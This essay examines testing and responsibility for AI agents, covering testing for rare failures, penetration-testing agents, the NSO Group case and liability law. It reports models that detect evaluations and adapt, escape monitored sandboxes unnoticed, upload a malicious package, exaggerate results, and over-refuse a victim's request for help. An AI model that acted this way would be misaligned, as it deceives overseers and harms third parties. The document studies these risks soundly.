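A maker can learn more from a small test by measuring how close the model came to failing. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) does this by estimating, for each prompt, the probability that the model will do the unwanted thing, even if every sampled answer was harmless. That probability might be one in a billion for one prompt and one in ten thousand for another.

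They found that the highest of these probabilities rises predictably as the number of prompts grows, so they can fit a curve to the riskiest prompts in a small sample and extend it to a much larger one. Their forecasts worked for up to a thousand times as many prompts as they had tested, and for behaviours as different as helping with dangerous chemistry and seeking power. Testing a few thousand prompts could therefore give reasonable warning of how a model will behave across a few million.

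This helps with small samples but not with unrepresentative ones, because it works only if the later prompts come from the same kind of source as the test prompts. Long jobs are also harder to test than single answers. An agent working overnight may take hundreds of steps, each depending on what its tools returned, and estimating the probability that it will delete a database takes a lot of computation.

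### A model that suspects it is being tested

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos 5.2 before its release. In 96% of runs of one test, the model considered whether it was being evaluated, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). An earlier model, Mythos Preview, suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts, as Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026) report in *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*. The two figures come from different tests, so they don't show exactly how fast such suspicion is growing. OpenAI has noticed it in its newer models too. A model that notices a test may give the answers its evaluators expect, as AIAIAI.FYI warns in *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026).

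Test awareness could greatly weaken the bound given by the rule of three. Suppose a model completes 3,000 runs without a failure, but in 96% of them it considers whether it is being tested. Only the other 120 runs show how it behaves when it does not consider this. If its behaviour depends on this, the upper bound on its failure rate in unsuspecting runs is 3/120, or 2.5%, which would allow 25,000 failures in a million uses instead of 1,000. Even this bound assumes that the model always writes down its suspicions.

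A model's suspicion that it is being tested may not weaken the evidence as much as it seems to. The model may consider that something is a test without concluding that it is, and it may behave the same way in either case. It may also have the same suspicion during ordinary work, which would make the tests more realistic than they look. A maker could check by measuring how often this suspicion arises during work for real customers, and by making some tests more convincing to see whether the model's behaviour gets worse. According to Pogorelec, Anthropic accepts that the suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

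A model's suspicion that it is being tested can also cause harm. Anthropic investigated several incidents in which Claude harmed real systems during cybersecurity tests, and found that Claude tended to disregard or misread evidence that it was on the real internet. In the most worrying case, Mythos 5 went to great lengths to upload a malicious package to the public repository from which most Python software is installed. An agent that believes nothing around it is real has less reason to be careful. A test may therefore make a suspicious model look better or worse than it will be in use, so the maker cannot correct the results by assuming they always err in the same direction.

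What a model can do also differs from what it usually does. In another experiment, AISI told models to escape from a simulated sandbox while a monitor watched their actions but could not read their reasoning. 凤凰网 reports that Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs. When it tried to escape the weakest sandbox, it got out unnoticed 45% of the time, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, so the released model may escape unnoticed less often. Still, if Mythos 5.2 misbehaves less often than Mythos 5 but is harder to catch, its makers and users will probably learn of a smaller share of its failures. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than AISI had expected.

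In the Volkswagen scandal of 2015, the company was to blame for a deception because its engineers had written software that detected emissions tests and made cars run cleanly only during them. There is no evidence that anyone at Anthropic intended anything similar. But a model-maker that knows its model can often detect when it is being tested would mislead people if it advertised a good test score without disclosing this.

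### What tests can still tell a buyer

Tests that predict failure rates poorly may still rank products well, as long as the tests' weaknesses affect every product about equally. Suppose an outside tester gives three agents the same 25 scenarios, runs each scenario equally often and counts how often each agent cheats. Agent A cheats in 1% of runs, agent B in 4% and agent C in 60%.

With 25 scenarios, an agent that always cheated in one and never in the others would score 4%. B's whole score could therefore come from a single scenario, and so could the gap between A and B. A buyer should not conclude much from either. But C must have cheated in at least 15 scenarios to reach its score, which a few badly designed tasks could not explain. The ranking would mislead buyers if C cheated more only because it was worse than the others at spotting tests, but that weakness would need to have a very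 large effect to account for a gap of more than fifty points.

Public rankings also affect what a tool-maker can be blamed for. Until someone measures how honest the leading models are, a company choosing one for unattended bookkeeping may reasonably assume they are about equal. Once a ranking like this one is public, the company needs a reason to pick C, and a low price is enough only if the company adds its own safeguards.

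### Testing as an excuse and as notice

Many people would say that a maker who tests a product properly and finds nothing wrong is not to blame for a failure that appears later. For example, a drug trial with 3,000 patients will probably miss a side effect that strikes one person in 100,000, and we do not usually blame the company when the first case appears after the drug goes on sale. We do expect the company to keep looking for such cases and to warn doctors when it finds one.

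This seems right for agents too, but the excuse has limits. A maker who knows the rule of three knows that 3,000 clean runs leave room for a thousand failures in a million uses, so it cannot claim to have ruled out a fault just because it had no evidence of one. How much this matters depends on the harm. A useful product may be worth a thousand badly worded emails, but it is not worth a thousand wiped databases. To be confident that its agent will wipe no more than one database in a million uses, a maker needs three million clean runs on realistic tasks. Making deletions reversible, as Railway did within days, is far easier and does not depend on the test being realistic.

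If a test does find failures, the maker knows that harm is coming, just as the tool-maker could expect cancelled appointments somewhere among its 10,000 clinics. The test results then count against the maker unless it can justify or reduce the risk. A review can therefore increase a maker's responsibility for later harm, because the maker can no longer claim ignorance.

The incidents that Anthropic investigated raise this problem. The company says its earlier system cards described milder forms of the same behaviour, although it considers the incidents more serious. *It was in the system card*, an unsigned blog post (onyxdigital), goes further and argues that "nothing was missed". According to the post, published results had shown how well the models could hack, but had not affected how anyone contained them during tests. For example, before its release, Claude Opus 5 had completed a simulated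 attack on a company network in eight out of ten attempts.

This criticism is strong, though it benefits from hindsight. A long system card contains many warnings, most of which never come true, and a company cannot treat each of them as an emergency. But a result showing that a model can take over a network bears so directly on how to contain the model that someone should have been responsible for acting on it. AISI did make that connection after its own agents acted against real people during a test. According to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), it paused its riskiest cyber tests until it had tightened internet access and begun monitoring the tests live.

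If knowledge increases responsibility, a cynical maker might decide not to test, to avoid blame. Suppose two companies sell bookkeeping agents that misdirect one statement in a thousand. One company measured the rate and published it, while the other never tested and truthfully says it had no idea. It would be perverse to blame only the first. Ignorance is a poor excuse for someone who should have found out, as with John, who threw away the gym's instruction booklet unread. A company selling an agent to handle bank details should find out how often it gets them wrong. The second company is to blame for failing to test and for selling a product whose risks it could not describe. The first is to blame only if one error in a thousand was too many for that work, or if it could easily have prevented more of them.

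Outside testers make it harder for a company to avoid learning inconvenient facts, but at present they depend on its cooperation. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) reports that in September Anthropic declined to let AISI test Mythos 5.1 before release. METR reviewed Mythos 5.2 without pay, and Anthropic could edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final wording. A company may choose its testers, but if it turns down an experienced one, it has a weaker claim to have done all it reasonably could.

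### What a maker should tell its users

Users can guard against a risk only if they know about it. Anthropic's customer page *Claude Mythos 5.2* says that the company tests its models extensively to make sure they meet its standards, and refers readers to the system card. Security specialists, who are among the main customers for Mythos, may well read the card, but the manager of a small clinic will not. She probably buys her agent from a tool-maker that never mentions it.

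The tool-maker should do that reading for her and then test its own product. If its agent cancelled appointments without asking in 12 of 10,000 test runs, the tool-maker should tell her exactly that, along with the conditions that made it more likely, such as a full diary. She can't act on a statement that the product has "passed rigorous safety testing". The tool-maker should also tell her about any common kind of work that the tests left out, and let her know when it changes the model.

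Percentages are also easier to plan around when converted into counts. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Mythos 5.1 reports unwanted workarounds in under 0.01% of the model's monitored responses. A clinic whose agent produces 20,000 responses a year would average fewer than two workarounds a year, if the agent's work resembles what Anthropic monitored. The clinic's manager can plan for that by checking the diary each morning.

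Some failures will be too rare to appear in any test, so a maker also has to watch what happens after release. By default, Anthropic keeps Mythos customers' data for 30 days to monitor safety. This is a drawback for anyone whose work is confidential, and the company is preparing a version in which the data stay on the customer's systems. A maker that promises to keep no data should admit that it may be slow to notice a new kind of failure.

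Even a full warning changes the tool-maker's obligations only to the people who read it. The clinic's manager can decide that 12 cancellations in 10,000 runs are worth the time she saves. The patient with the infected wound never saw that figure. If his appointment is one of those cancelled, both the manager and the tool-maker must be able to tell him why they thought the risk was acceptable.

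## Autonomous tools for breaking into computer systems

A penetration test is an authorised attempt to break into a computer system to find its weaknesses. Companies pay for these tests so they can fix the weaknesses before criminals exploit them. AI agents can now do much of this work, but the same agents could also attack a company that never agreed to a test. OpenAI could say in its defence that it had not told its agents to attack Hugging Face. The maker of a penetration-testing agent, however, builds it to break into computers, and so has more reason to expect that it might break into one without permission.

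### How older tools divided responsibility

Suppose the clinic hires a tester called Priya. Their contract lists the machines she may attack, the hours she may work and the data she must leave alone. She starts with a scanner such as Nessus, which checks each machine for known flaws. She then uses Metasploit, which packages known attacks as ready-made modules, to find out whether a flaw would let an intruder in. Metasploit runs the module she picks against the address she types. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (Happe, Cito and Wachter, 2026) describes such tools as passive instruments of the operator's intent.

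Responsibility was fairly easy to assign because there were limits on what the tool could do, who could use it and whom they could attack. Metasploit had a fixed collection of modules, each with a known purpose. Using them took skill, and testers usually learned the profession's ethics as they acquired it. The target had also consented. If Priya typed the wrong address and crashed a neighbour's server, she was careless. If a module deleted files when its description said it only read them, its author was at fault. If the clinic listed a machine that belonged to someone else, it had given permission it had no right to give. That mistake is easy to make because the clinic's booking system runs on its host's computers, and the manager cannot consent for the host.

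Criminals could learn Metasploit too, and Happe and colleagues say it gave many more people access to ready-made attacks. But a criminal still had to choose the victim and direct the attack, so there was little doubt about who was responsible for the break-in.

### Disputes over publishing and exporting the tools

Security researchers have argued since the 1990s about whether to publish what they find. Supporters of full disclosure published flaws and attack tools openly because they thought companies would otherwise ignore the problem. Software vendors preferred responsible disclosure, in which the finder tells the vendor privately and allows time for a repair before publishing. Universities had a related argument about whether to teach hacking. Pike and, separately, Jamil and Khan, all cited by Happe and colleagues, conclude that defenders have to learn how attacks work, but that courses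 need safeguards such as supervision and codes of conduct.

In 2013 the governments in the Wassenaar Arrangement, an agreement on exports of weapons and goods with military uses, added intrusion software to their list of controlled exports. Critics objected that the rule would obstruct ordinary research, such as sending details of a flaw to a colleague abroad or claiming a foreign company's reward for reporting one. The United States declined to adopt the rule as first written, and the members later narrowed it to allow such work.

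Biologists have review boards for research that could help someone make a weapon, and Happe and colleagues suggest that similar boards could review dangerous hacking models before publication. They also note that the comparison is imperfect because a biological laboratory is too expensive for most people, while almost anyone can afford to use a language model.

Responsible disclosure gave tool-makers a clear way to behave well. They could warn the vendor and wait until customers had installed a fix, after which publishing an attack on the flaw did little harm. Happe and colleagues point out that an agent does not fit this procedure, because its maker gives it methods and a general goal and leaves it to look for flaws itself. The maker has no single vendor to warn and cannot make the release safe just by waiting, since the agent can look for another flaw when one is fixed.

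### Three limits that weaken together

Happe and colleagues argue that agents are "indeterminate" in three ways. The agents' behaviour is hard to predict or explain, because a non-deterministic policy picks each action and the model's stated reasons may be made up afterwards. Their impact is open-ended, because a general-purpose agent can attack any target, and instructions hidden in a website it scans could redirect it to attack somebody else. The number and skill of their users are also unknown, because a person can now ask for a complicated attack in plain English.

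Each kind of uncertainty existed before, but something else usually kept the risk down:

| Tool | What was uncertain | What kept the risk down |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzer, which feeds software unusual inputs to find faults | What it would find | Few people had the equipment, and it produced only a list of faults |
| Nessus, used in a power plant | What a scan would do to delicate machinery | Few people had access to the plant, and the contract set limits |
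| Metasploit | Who would use it | The modules were fixed and the operator chose the target |
| Penetration-testing agent | Behaviour, impact and users | Only the limits that its maker or user adds |

The combination matters because the increases multiply. Suppose that ten times as many people use a tool, that it strays outside the agreed target ten times as often per use, and that each mistake does ten times the damage. Total damage then rises a thousandfold (10 × 10 × 10), compared with tenfold if only the number of users had risen.

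Happe and colleagues conclude that limits on one of these dimensions can no longer compensate for the others. That seems too strong for honest users. A firewall that lets Priya's agent reach only the machines in her contract would prevent most accidents, even if the model is inventive and she is inexperienced. The firewall would have to hold, though, and OpenAI's sandbox did not. It also wouldn't stop a criminal, who would enter the victim's address as the agreed target. Happe and colleagues make a similar point about requiring a human to approve each step. They call this a safety measure, not a security measure, because anyone can approve an attack on a stranger.

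Inexperienced users can also do harm without attacking anyone. The volunteers who maintain cURL, a free program that billions of devices use to transfer data, used to pay people who reported security flaws. They then received many reports written with AI, and the share that described a real flaw fell from about 15% to 5% in 2025. The project stopped paying early in 2026. The people who sent these reports were careless, because they left the volunteers to do checks they should have done themselves. The reports have since improved so much that the maintainers now spend hours a day reading good ones.

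### A careful tool-maker and a stronger model

Happe and colleagues use a thought experiment to ask how much a tool-maker can be expected to foresee:

1. A tool-maker builds a penetration-testing agent with the best safeguards then available, including some that keep it away from systems outside the agreed target.
2. Later, the user puts a different model into the tool, or the model-maker upgrades the old one. Nobody changes the tool itself.
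3. The new model is strong enough to get past the safeguards, and the agent can now do things that the tool-maker never meant it to do.
4. When the tool-maker built the tool, it could not reasonably have anticipated either the new ability or the way round the safeguards.

They conclude that the tool-maker still helped cause the harm and may keep some responsibility because of its role, but that there is a weaker basis for blaming it. Blaming it anyway would backdate accountability to a time when it lacked the necessary knowledge and control. Under Floridi's rule, by contrast, the tool-maker would be fully responsible by default.

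The conclusion about blame follows easily from the fourth step, which assumes that nobody could have seen the problem coming. That may have been true of a prototype from early 2023, when the commonly used models were poor at hacking, but it is much harder to believe now. Around November 2025, a new generation of models made an existing penetration-testing tool called cochise 16 to 25 times as successful. Happe and Cito, who built cochise, have seen for themselves how much a new model can change an old tool.

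A tool-maker today can be almost certain that someone will replace the model in its tool with a stronger one, but it can't know which safeguard will fail or how. Whether that excuses the tool-maker depends on how specifically it has to foresee the failure, and here general foresight seems to be enough. Similarly, someone who sells a pen built for calves should expect a customer to put a bull in it, even if they can't predict which rail will break.

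A tool-maker with this kind of foresight can repeat its tests for each new model and make the tool refuse to start with an untested one. It can also put the important limits outside the model's control, for instance in a firewall on another machine. Volunteers who give their tool away can't be expected to retest it forever, but they can tell users when they stopped testing.

Responsibility also depends on who replaced the model. A user who removes the version check and installs an untested model takes over a decision that the tool-maker tried to keep. Happe and colleagues hold more generally that users remain responsible for the foreseeable actions of an agent they delegate authority to, unless the model or tool contains something malicious that was hidden from them. If the model-maker upgraded the model without notice, the user and the tool-maker may both have been unaware of the change,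 and the model-maker would owe them an explanation.

The tool-maker's causal contribution is also uncertain, because the model might have succeeded without the tool. Suppose the new model breaks into 40% of a set of practice systems with the tool and 38% with only an ordinary command line. The tool then adds very little, and an attacker who lacked it would probably have succeeded anyway. If the model managed only 5% without the tool, the tool-maker's contribution would be large. Happe and colleagues recommend that tool-makers test with at least two models, to separate the tool's contribution from the model's. Testing the model without the tool would also help.

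### What 54 research teams did about misuse

Researchers have published many of these agents. In *Recognition Without Mitigation*, Happe and Cito examined how 54 of the papers that introduced them dealt with ethics. They selected 35 of the 215 papers returned by a search of the Scopus database in June 2026, then added 19 of the 186 papers that cited either of two early studies. Each paper had to present a working agent that carried out attacks and report results from running it. Happe and Cito excluded benchmarks, and chatbots that only gave advice.

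Happe scored each paper on eleven dimensions. These came partly from the Menlo Report, a 2012 statement of ethical principles for computer research, and partly from the 2026 rules of six security conferences. Two AI models scored the papers again as a check, and both researchers reviewed the disagreements.

| Dimension | Papers out of 54 |
|---|---|
| Ethics statement | 37, of which 20 had a separate section |
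| People affected and their benefits | 54 named at least one group, 30 more than one |
| Harms and benefits | 24 mentioned both, 4 weighed them explicitly |
| Possible misuse | 31 recognised it |
| Effect of stronger future models | 9 mentioned it, 2 as a danger |
| Protection of the experiment | 49 described at least one measure |
| Ethics review | 1 mentioned a screening, 9 others may have needed a review |
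| New flaws reported to the vendor | 1 found a flaw and reported it |
| Ways round a model's safeguards | 9 used one, and none reported it to the model-maker |
| Release | 21 published the code, 6 only the prompts, and 4 restricted access for security reasons |
| Advice for defenders | 17 gave some, 4 of them specific to AI attackers |

Of the papers, 57% recognised that someone might misuse the agent, but only 15% reported a concrete measure against misuse. Happe and Cito counted a measure as concrete if the researchers had reported a flaw or a bypass, restricted access to the agent, or given defenders advice specific to AI attackers. By comparison, 91% of the papers described how the researchers had protected their own experiment, for example by running the agent in a sandbox.

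The size of the gap depends partly on what counts as a precaution. Most of these agents used well-known attacks, against which the best defence may be ordinary advice such as installing updates. If such advice counts, the 15% rises to 33%. Another 23 papers did not say whether their code was available, and some of those researchers may have kept it private on purpose. On the most generous count, which treats all of them as having done so, 70% took some measure. Researchers may also have taken precautions that their papers do not mention.

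The 91% still matters, because a team that puts its agent in a sandbox knows that the agent could harm a computer it was not supposed to touch. If the team then publishes the code without limits on its use, it has protected its own machines from a danger that it leaves everyone else to deal with. Teams have good reasons to publish, since others need the code to check the results. But 27 of the 54 teams released code or prompts, and 16 of those 27 gave no advice to defenders and took no other measure.

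Seven papers discussed stronger future models only as a benefit, because they would make the agent work better. A researcher who can foresee this improvement can also foresee that the agent will get better at breaking into computers it was not meant to target.

Happe and Cito trace the habit of getting round a model's refusals to the two early studies they started from, one of which was their own. They doubt that the new conference rules will change much, because most of the rules ask researchers to discuss harm and few require them to prevent it.

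### When the user intends the harm

In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were working for the Chinese state had used Claude to try to spy on about thirty organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the break-ins succeeded. Anthropic estimated that Claude had done 80 to 90% of the work and that people had stepped in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The hackers had told Claude that it was working for a security firm on a defensive test, and had divided the attack into tasks that looked harmless on their own. Claude also exaggerated some of its results, for example by presenting public information as secret.

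There is no responsibility gap here, because the hackers chose the targets and wanted the break-ins. Saving 80 to 90% of the labour does not change how much blame they deserve. Happe and colleagues exclude malicious hackers from their analysis because such hackers ignore the profession's ethics. That makes sense for a paper that offers recommendations, but hackers who ignore those ethics are no less to blame for violating them.

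Anthropic's share of the responsibility is harder to assess. It had published a report on criminal uses of Claude earlier that year, so it could expect more of them. But a model cannot easily check a claim that the target has agreed to a test, and Claude had only the hackers' word, not a signed contract like Priya's. A locksmith who opens one door for a convincing stranger may have made an honest mistake, but should become suspicious when the same stranger wants thirty doors opened. Anthropic could notice such a pattern and did, but only after some of the break-ins had succeeded. It then closed the accounts and warned the victims. Its responsibility seems real but limited, and it would be greater if the same trick worked again.

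In late June 2026, an agent broke into a company's database server, damaged the data and left a ransom note. Clark, who works at Sysdig, the security company that discovered the attack, called it agentic ransomware in *JADEPUFFER* (2026) and named whoever was behind it JadePuffer. According to CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware*, the agent ran more than 600 separate pieces of code and once corrected a failed step in 31 seconds. The Next Web's *Researchers say an AI agent just ran a ransomware attack* (2026) reports that the agent wiped a live database and that the victim could never have met the ransom demand.

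Clark told CyberScoop that a person had chosen the victim and set up the servers for the attack and the stolen data. The agent also used a password that did not come from the victim's systems, which suggests that someone had obtained it in an earlier break-in. Some descriptions of the attack could therefore mislead people about responsibility. The Next Web wrote that there was "no human at the keyboard", and Happe and colleagues describe the attack as the work of a language model alone.

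It is unclear whether the person who sent the agent wanted the data destroyed or the agent went further than planned. Extortionists normally have a reason to keep data recoverable, since otherwise nobody will pay the next time. But this makes little difference to blame, because someone who sends an agent to hold a company's data hostage has no right to impose any of the risks, including the risk that the agent will destroy the data.

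Sysdig found signs that the attacker had used several models. Each model-maker may therefore have seen only part of the attack, as with the agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh. That weakens the case for blaming any one of them, but it gives them a reason to share warnings with each other.

### A seller that blamed its customers

NSO Group, an Israeli company, sells Pegasus, a program that secretly takes over phones. In 2019 Pegasus reached about 1,400 devices through WhatsApp. The targets included journalists, human rights activists and dissidents. WhatsApp sued NSO that October. NSO has long said that only its government customers operate Pegasus, that it does not know whom they target, and that they are therefore responsible for any abuse.

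NSO Group first claimed the legal immunity of the states it worked for. Lubin (2025), in *Unpacking WhatsApp’s Legal Triumph Over NSO Group*, explains that an appeals court rejected this in 2021 because a private company does not become immune by having governments as clients. Evidence from NSO's own executives then undermined its other defence, that only clients operate the system. According to court filings quoted in The Record's *Testimony from NSO Group raises questions about its culpability for spyware abuses*, a customer had only to enter a phone number and press "Install". NSO had obtained the WhatsApp accounts and controlled the servers that planted the spyware and delivered the data. NSO stood by its claim.

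In *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (2024), Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found NSO liable for breaking federal and Californian hacking laws and WhatsApp's terms of service. She rejected NSO's argument that its customers did the spying, because the federal law also covers people who conspire with a hacker. She inferred intent because NSO had redesigned its Pegasus spyware to avoid detection after WhatsApp closed the original flaw.

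Lubin considers the ruling a limited precedent. NSO had made its code available only to Israeli citizens in Israel, so the judge penalized it by deciding some disputed points against it. If future defendants hand over their evidence, courts will have to decide those points on the evidence. The finding on federal hacking law did not depend on the penalty, though it left open whether a company can sue when hackers take information only from its users' phones.

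In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 in compensation and $167.3 million in punitive damages, about 376 times as much. That October Hamilton limited the punitive damages to nine times the compensation:

- Punitive damages: 9 × $444,719 = $4,002,471
- Total: $4,447,190

According to CyberScoop's *Judge forbids NSO Group from targeting WhatsApp users*, the judge explained that courts had not yet seen enough cases of unlawful phone surveillance to call NSO's conduct "particularly egregious". She also permanently banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp, but the ban does not cover its customers. NSO had charged up to $6.8 million for a one-year licence to attack phones through WhatsApp, so a single sale could have paid the whole reduced award.

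NSO has appealed against the findings on liability, the ban and the damages (Knight Institute, *WhatsApp v. NSO Group*, 2026), and was still filing arguments in August (MLex, *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation*, 2026). On 16 October 2026 Hamilton refused to hold NSO in contempt of the ban. WhatsApp had linked 23 new accounts to the company but would not disclose how, so the court could not check the evidence (Rijo, *WhatsApp loses contempt bid against NSO over 23 alleged spyware accounts*, 2026). A digital rights lawyer said that requiring such disclosure would lead to "complete impunity" for spyware companies (Smalley, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*, 2026). AI companies that catch hackers using their models could face the same difficulty, because explaining in court how they recognised an attacker would show others how to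 avoid detection.

People whose phones were attacked with Pegasus have had less success in court than WhatsApp. Journalists at El Faro, a Central American news organisation, sued NSO in the same federal district. The Knight Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group* reports that the court dismissed their case on 30 September 2026 and that they plan to appeal. WhatsApp's compensation covers its own costs in dealing with the attack and is not for the people whose phones were targeted.

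Morally, NSO's defence fails for a simple reason. Its customers were to blame for choosing to spy on journalists, but that does not make NSO less to blame for carrying out the attacks on their behalf. If it really did not know who the targets were, it had arranged its business so as not to find out. The defence might work better for some makers of AI agents, because their part in an attack can be quite different:

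| | NSO Group | Anthropic in the espionage campaign | Researcher who publishes a hacking agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Purpose of the product | Taking over phones in secret | General work, including programming | Testing systems with permission |
| Who chose the victims | Government customers | The hackers | Whoever downloads the agent |
| Where the attack ran | On servers that NSO controlled | The model ran on a service that Anthropic could cut off | On the user's own machines |
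| Response to being found out or blocked | Redesigned the product to avoid detection | Closed the accounts and warned victims | Can warn people but not recall the agent |

A company that sells automated penetration tests as an online service resembles NSO more than the researcher does. Its customers may do little more than type an address and press a button, while the company's own computers carry out the attack. The company therefore has to make sure that the system's owner has agreed to the test. One way is to ask the customer to place an agreed code on the system beforehand, which a stranger could not normally do. A company that relies only on a box marked "I have permission" would have trouble blaming its customers for an unauthorized attack.

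### Open release or restricted access

The old dispute about publishing hacking tools now extends to AI models. Makers of open-weight models let anyone download the trained model and run it on their own computers. A maker can instead keep the model on its own servers and decide who may use it and for what, which the researcher Toby Shevlane calls structured access. The maker can then watch for abuse, close accounts and loosen or tighten the rules as it learns more, none of which it can do once people have their own copies.

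Restricting access has already helped defenders. Anthropic limited its Mythos Preview model to a group that included Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. Mozilla fixed 423 security flaws in April 2026, compared with an average of 21.5 a month in 2025. Firefox's users benefited without having access to the model.

But a maker can also be wrong about who should be allowed to use a model. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face while running with their safeguards against hacking switched off. Hugging Face wanted to use Claude Opus to investigate, but Happe and colleagues report that Claude refused because of its cybersecurity safeguards, so Hugging Face used an open-weight model instead.

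The refusal is understandable, because the records of an attack contain the attacker's commands, and a request to explain them can look like a request for help repeating the attack. A mistaken refusal is forgivable if the company can quickly reach someone who will correct it, but less so if the maker has not arranged this, since people under attack are an obvious group to plan for. Makers could verify hospitals, hosting companies and security firms before they need help. A small clinic will probably never register, so it would need help from a security firm or public agency that has.

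Access also depends on politics. In April 2026 the American government opposed Anthropic's plan to let more companies use Mythos. Happe and colleagues worry that, because firms in the United States and China make most of the leading models, everyone else depends on decisions made in those two countries. An open-weight model avoids this dependence and lets organisations that cannot afford a professional tester check their own systems.

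Open-weight models give criminals the same chance, however, and criminals can remove the safeguards. The need for powerful hardware has kept many of them out, but recent research suggests that small models can now perform competitively in penetration testing. Happe and colleagues generally favour open-weight models because they help defenders and improve transparency, yet recommend keeping models with offensive abilities closed and vetting customers. These two positions are awkward to combine, because a model that is good at finding flaws is usually as useful to attackers as to defenders.

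Delaying the open release of such a model by a few months gives defenders time to repair their systems, even if, as the maker may argue, a rival will soon publish something equally good. Mozilla repaired 423 flaws in one month. A maker that releases its model openly therefore needs a reason why release could not wait. A maker that keeps its model closed has to keep watching for abuse and responding to defenders for as long as it sells access. When the evidence is balanced, it seems better to begin with restricted access, because a maker can release a model later but cannot get back the copies that people have downloaded.

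## Laws and bills that assign liability for agents

Courts have mostly had to judge harm by agents under laws written for people and ordinary products. For example, the US hacking law requires intent, so California relied on unfair competition and public nuisance law when it sued OpenAI. Legislators have begun to write rules specifically for AI. These rules differ in whom they hold liable and on what grounds, and some would hold people liable even if they did nothing wrong.

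### California bars one excuse

Since 1 January 2026, California has barred defendants from arguing that an AI "autonomously caused the harm". The rule comes from Assembly Bill 316, now section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, and applies to anyone who "developed, modified, or used" AI that allegedly harmed the plaintiff.

The law firm Baker Botts calls the ban "narrow but targeted". Defendants keep every other defence, and three of these matter most for agents:

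- Causation: the AI did not cause the harm, or the harm would have happened anyway.
- Foreseeability: a reasonable person in the defendant's position would not have expected harm of this kind.
- Comparative fault: another person or organisation was partly or mostly at fault.

The state senate clarified these points in late amendments, according to the California Legislature's *AB 316* analysis. They keep the law from making every developer liable for every harm, but defendants could use the foreseeability defence to revive the banned argument, because "nobody could have predicted that the agent would do this" sounds much like "the agent did it by itself". A court can distinguish the two by looking at what the company knew about such agents when it released or used one, regardless of what that agent did later. California has rejected Matthias's inference from a lack of control to a lack of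 responsibility, but it has kept the knowledge condition for blame.

If an AI system counted as an "entity" under the comparative fault defence, a jury could assign it 60% of the fault, and the company would avoid paying most of the damages. That would defeat the purpose of the law, so courts will presumably count only people and organisations as entities.

AB 316 does not by itself make anyone liable. A plaintiff still needs a legal ground for the claim, which in California is often that the defendant failed to take ordinary care. A Stanford white paper takes a similar view, arguing that autonomy alone should not create a responsibility gap (Lee, Ryan and colleagues, 2026, *When Your AI Agent Acts on Its Own*).

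### A damaged server and three kinds of liability

According to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026), a user in Australia wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, and his agent allegedly broke into the booking software and cancelled another person's place. In a more expensive hypothetical case, Nora asks her agent to book a pitch at a small campsite, which is full. The agent finds a flaw in the booking page, breaks into the server to make room for her, and corrupts the disk. Felix, who owns the campsite, loses $9,000 in bookings and pays $3,000 to recover family photographs he kept on the same machine.

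**Negligence** makes people pay for harm that results from their failure to take reasonable care. Learned Hand, one of the judges in the *T.J. Hooper* case about the tugs without radios, later expressed the idea as an inequality:

B < P × L

B is the cost of a precaution, P is the probability of harm without it, and L is the size of the loss. Leaving out a precaution is careless if it would have cost less than the harm it could be expected to prevent. Suppose that agents like Nora's do this kind of damage once in 100,000 bookings:

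P × L = 1/100,000 × $12,000 = $0.12

If a filter costing 2 cents a booking would have stopped the break-in, the tool-maker was negligent to leave it out. But if only a human reviewer costing 50 cents a booking would have stopped it, the tool-maker took reasonable care without one, and Felix bears the whole loss. Hawthorne raises this problem in *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, asking whether negligence is an adequate framework if reasonable care cannot remove the risk to third parties.

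Nora was probably not negligent, since she asked for an ordinary booking. Felix may have been negligent if he ignored a warning to repair the flaw. If a jury put 20% of the fault on him, his award would fall from $12,000 to $9,600, much as McGee's share of the fault reduced what Tesla owed.

**Strict liability** makes someone pay for harm without proof that they were careless. For products, the claimant usually has to show a defect. An agent that breaks into a campsite's server because the campsite is full seems defective in the ordinary sense, however carefully its maker tested it. But American courts often ask whether a reasonable alternative design was available, which brings back much of the question of whether the maker was careful. For a few activities, such as blasting with explosives, the claimant doesn't have to show a defect either. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of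 Washington, told Axios that courts are unlikely to impose strict liability on AI makers under current law, at least if they consider AI socially useful.

The economist Steven Shavell compared strict liability and negligence in 1980. If courts judge care correctly, both rules lead the tool-maker to take the same precautions, because it will buy a 2-cent filter to avoid 12 cents of expected damages but will not hire a 50-cent reviewer. The rules differ in who pays for harm that is too expensive to prevent. Under strict liability, the tool-maker pays and adds about 12 cents to the price of a booking. Under negligence, people like Felix pay, and the price leaves this cost out.

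**Vicarious liability** makes one person pay for another's wrong because of their relationship. An employer has to pay if a delivery driver carelessly hits someone on the job, but usually not if the driver was on a private errand. Nora's agent broke in to get her a pitch, so it was acting on her behalf. If courts treated it like an employee, she would owe Felix $12,000 without having done anything careless.

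The security expert Bruce Schneier (2026) favours this approach, arguing in *AI and Liability* that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them. Otherwise, he says, a company could avoid responsibility for mistakes by replacing its staff with AI. He cites Air Canada, whose chatbot had promised a passenger a discount. The airline argued that the bot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", but it lost the case.

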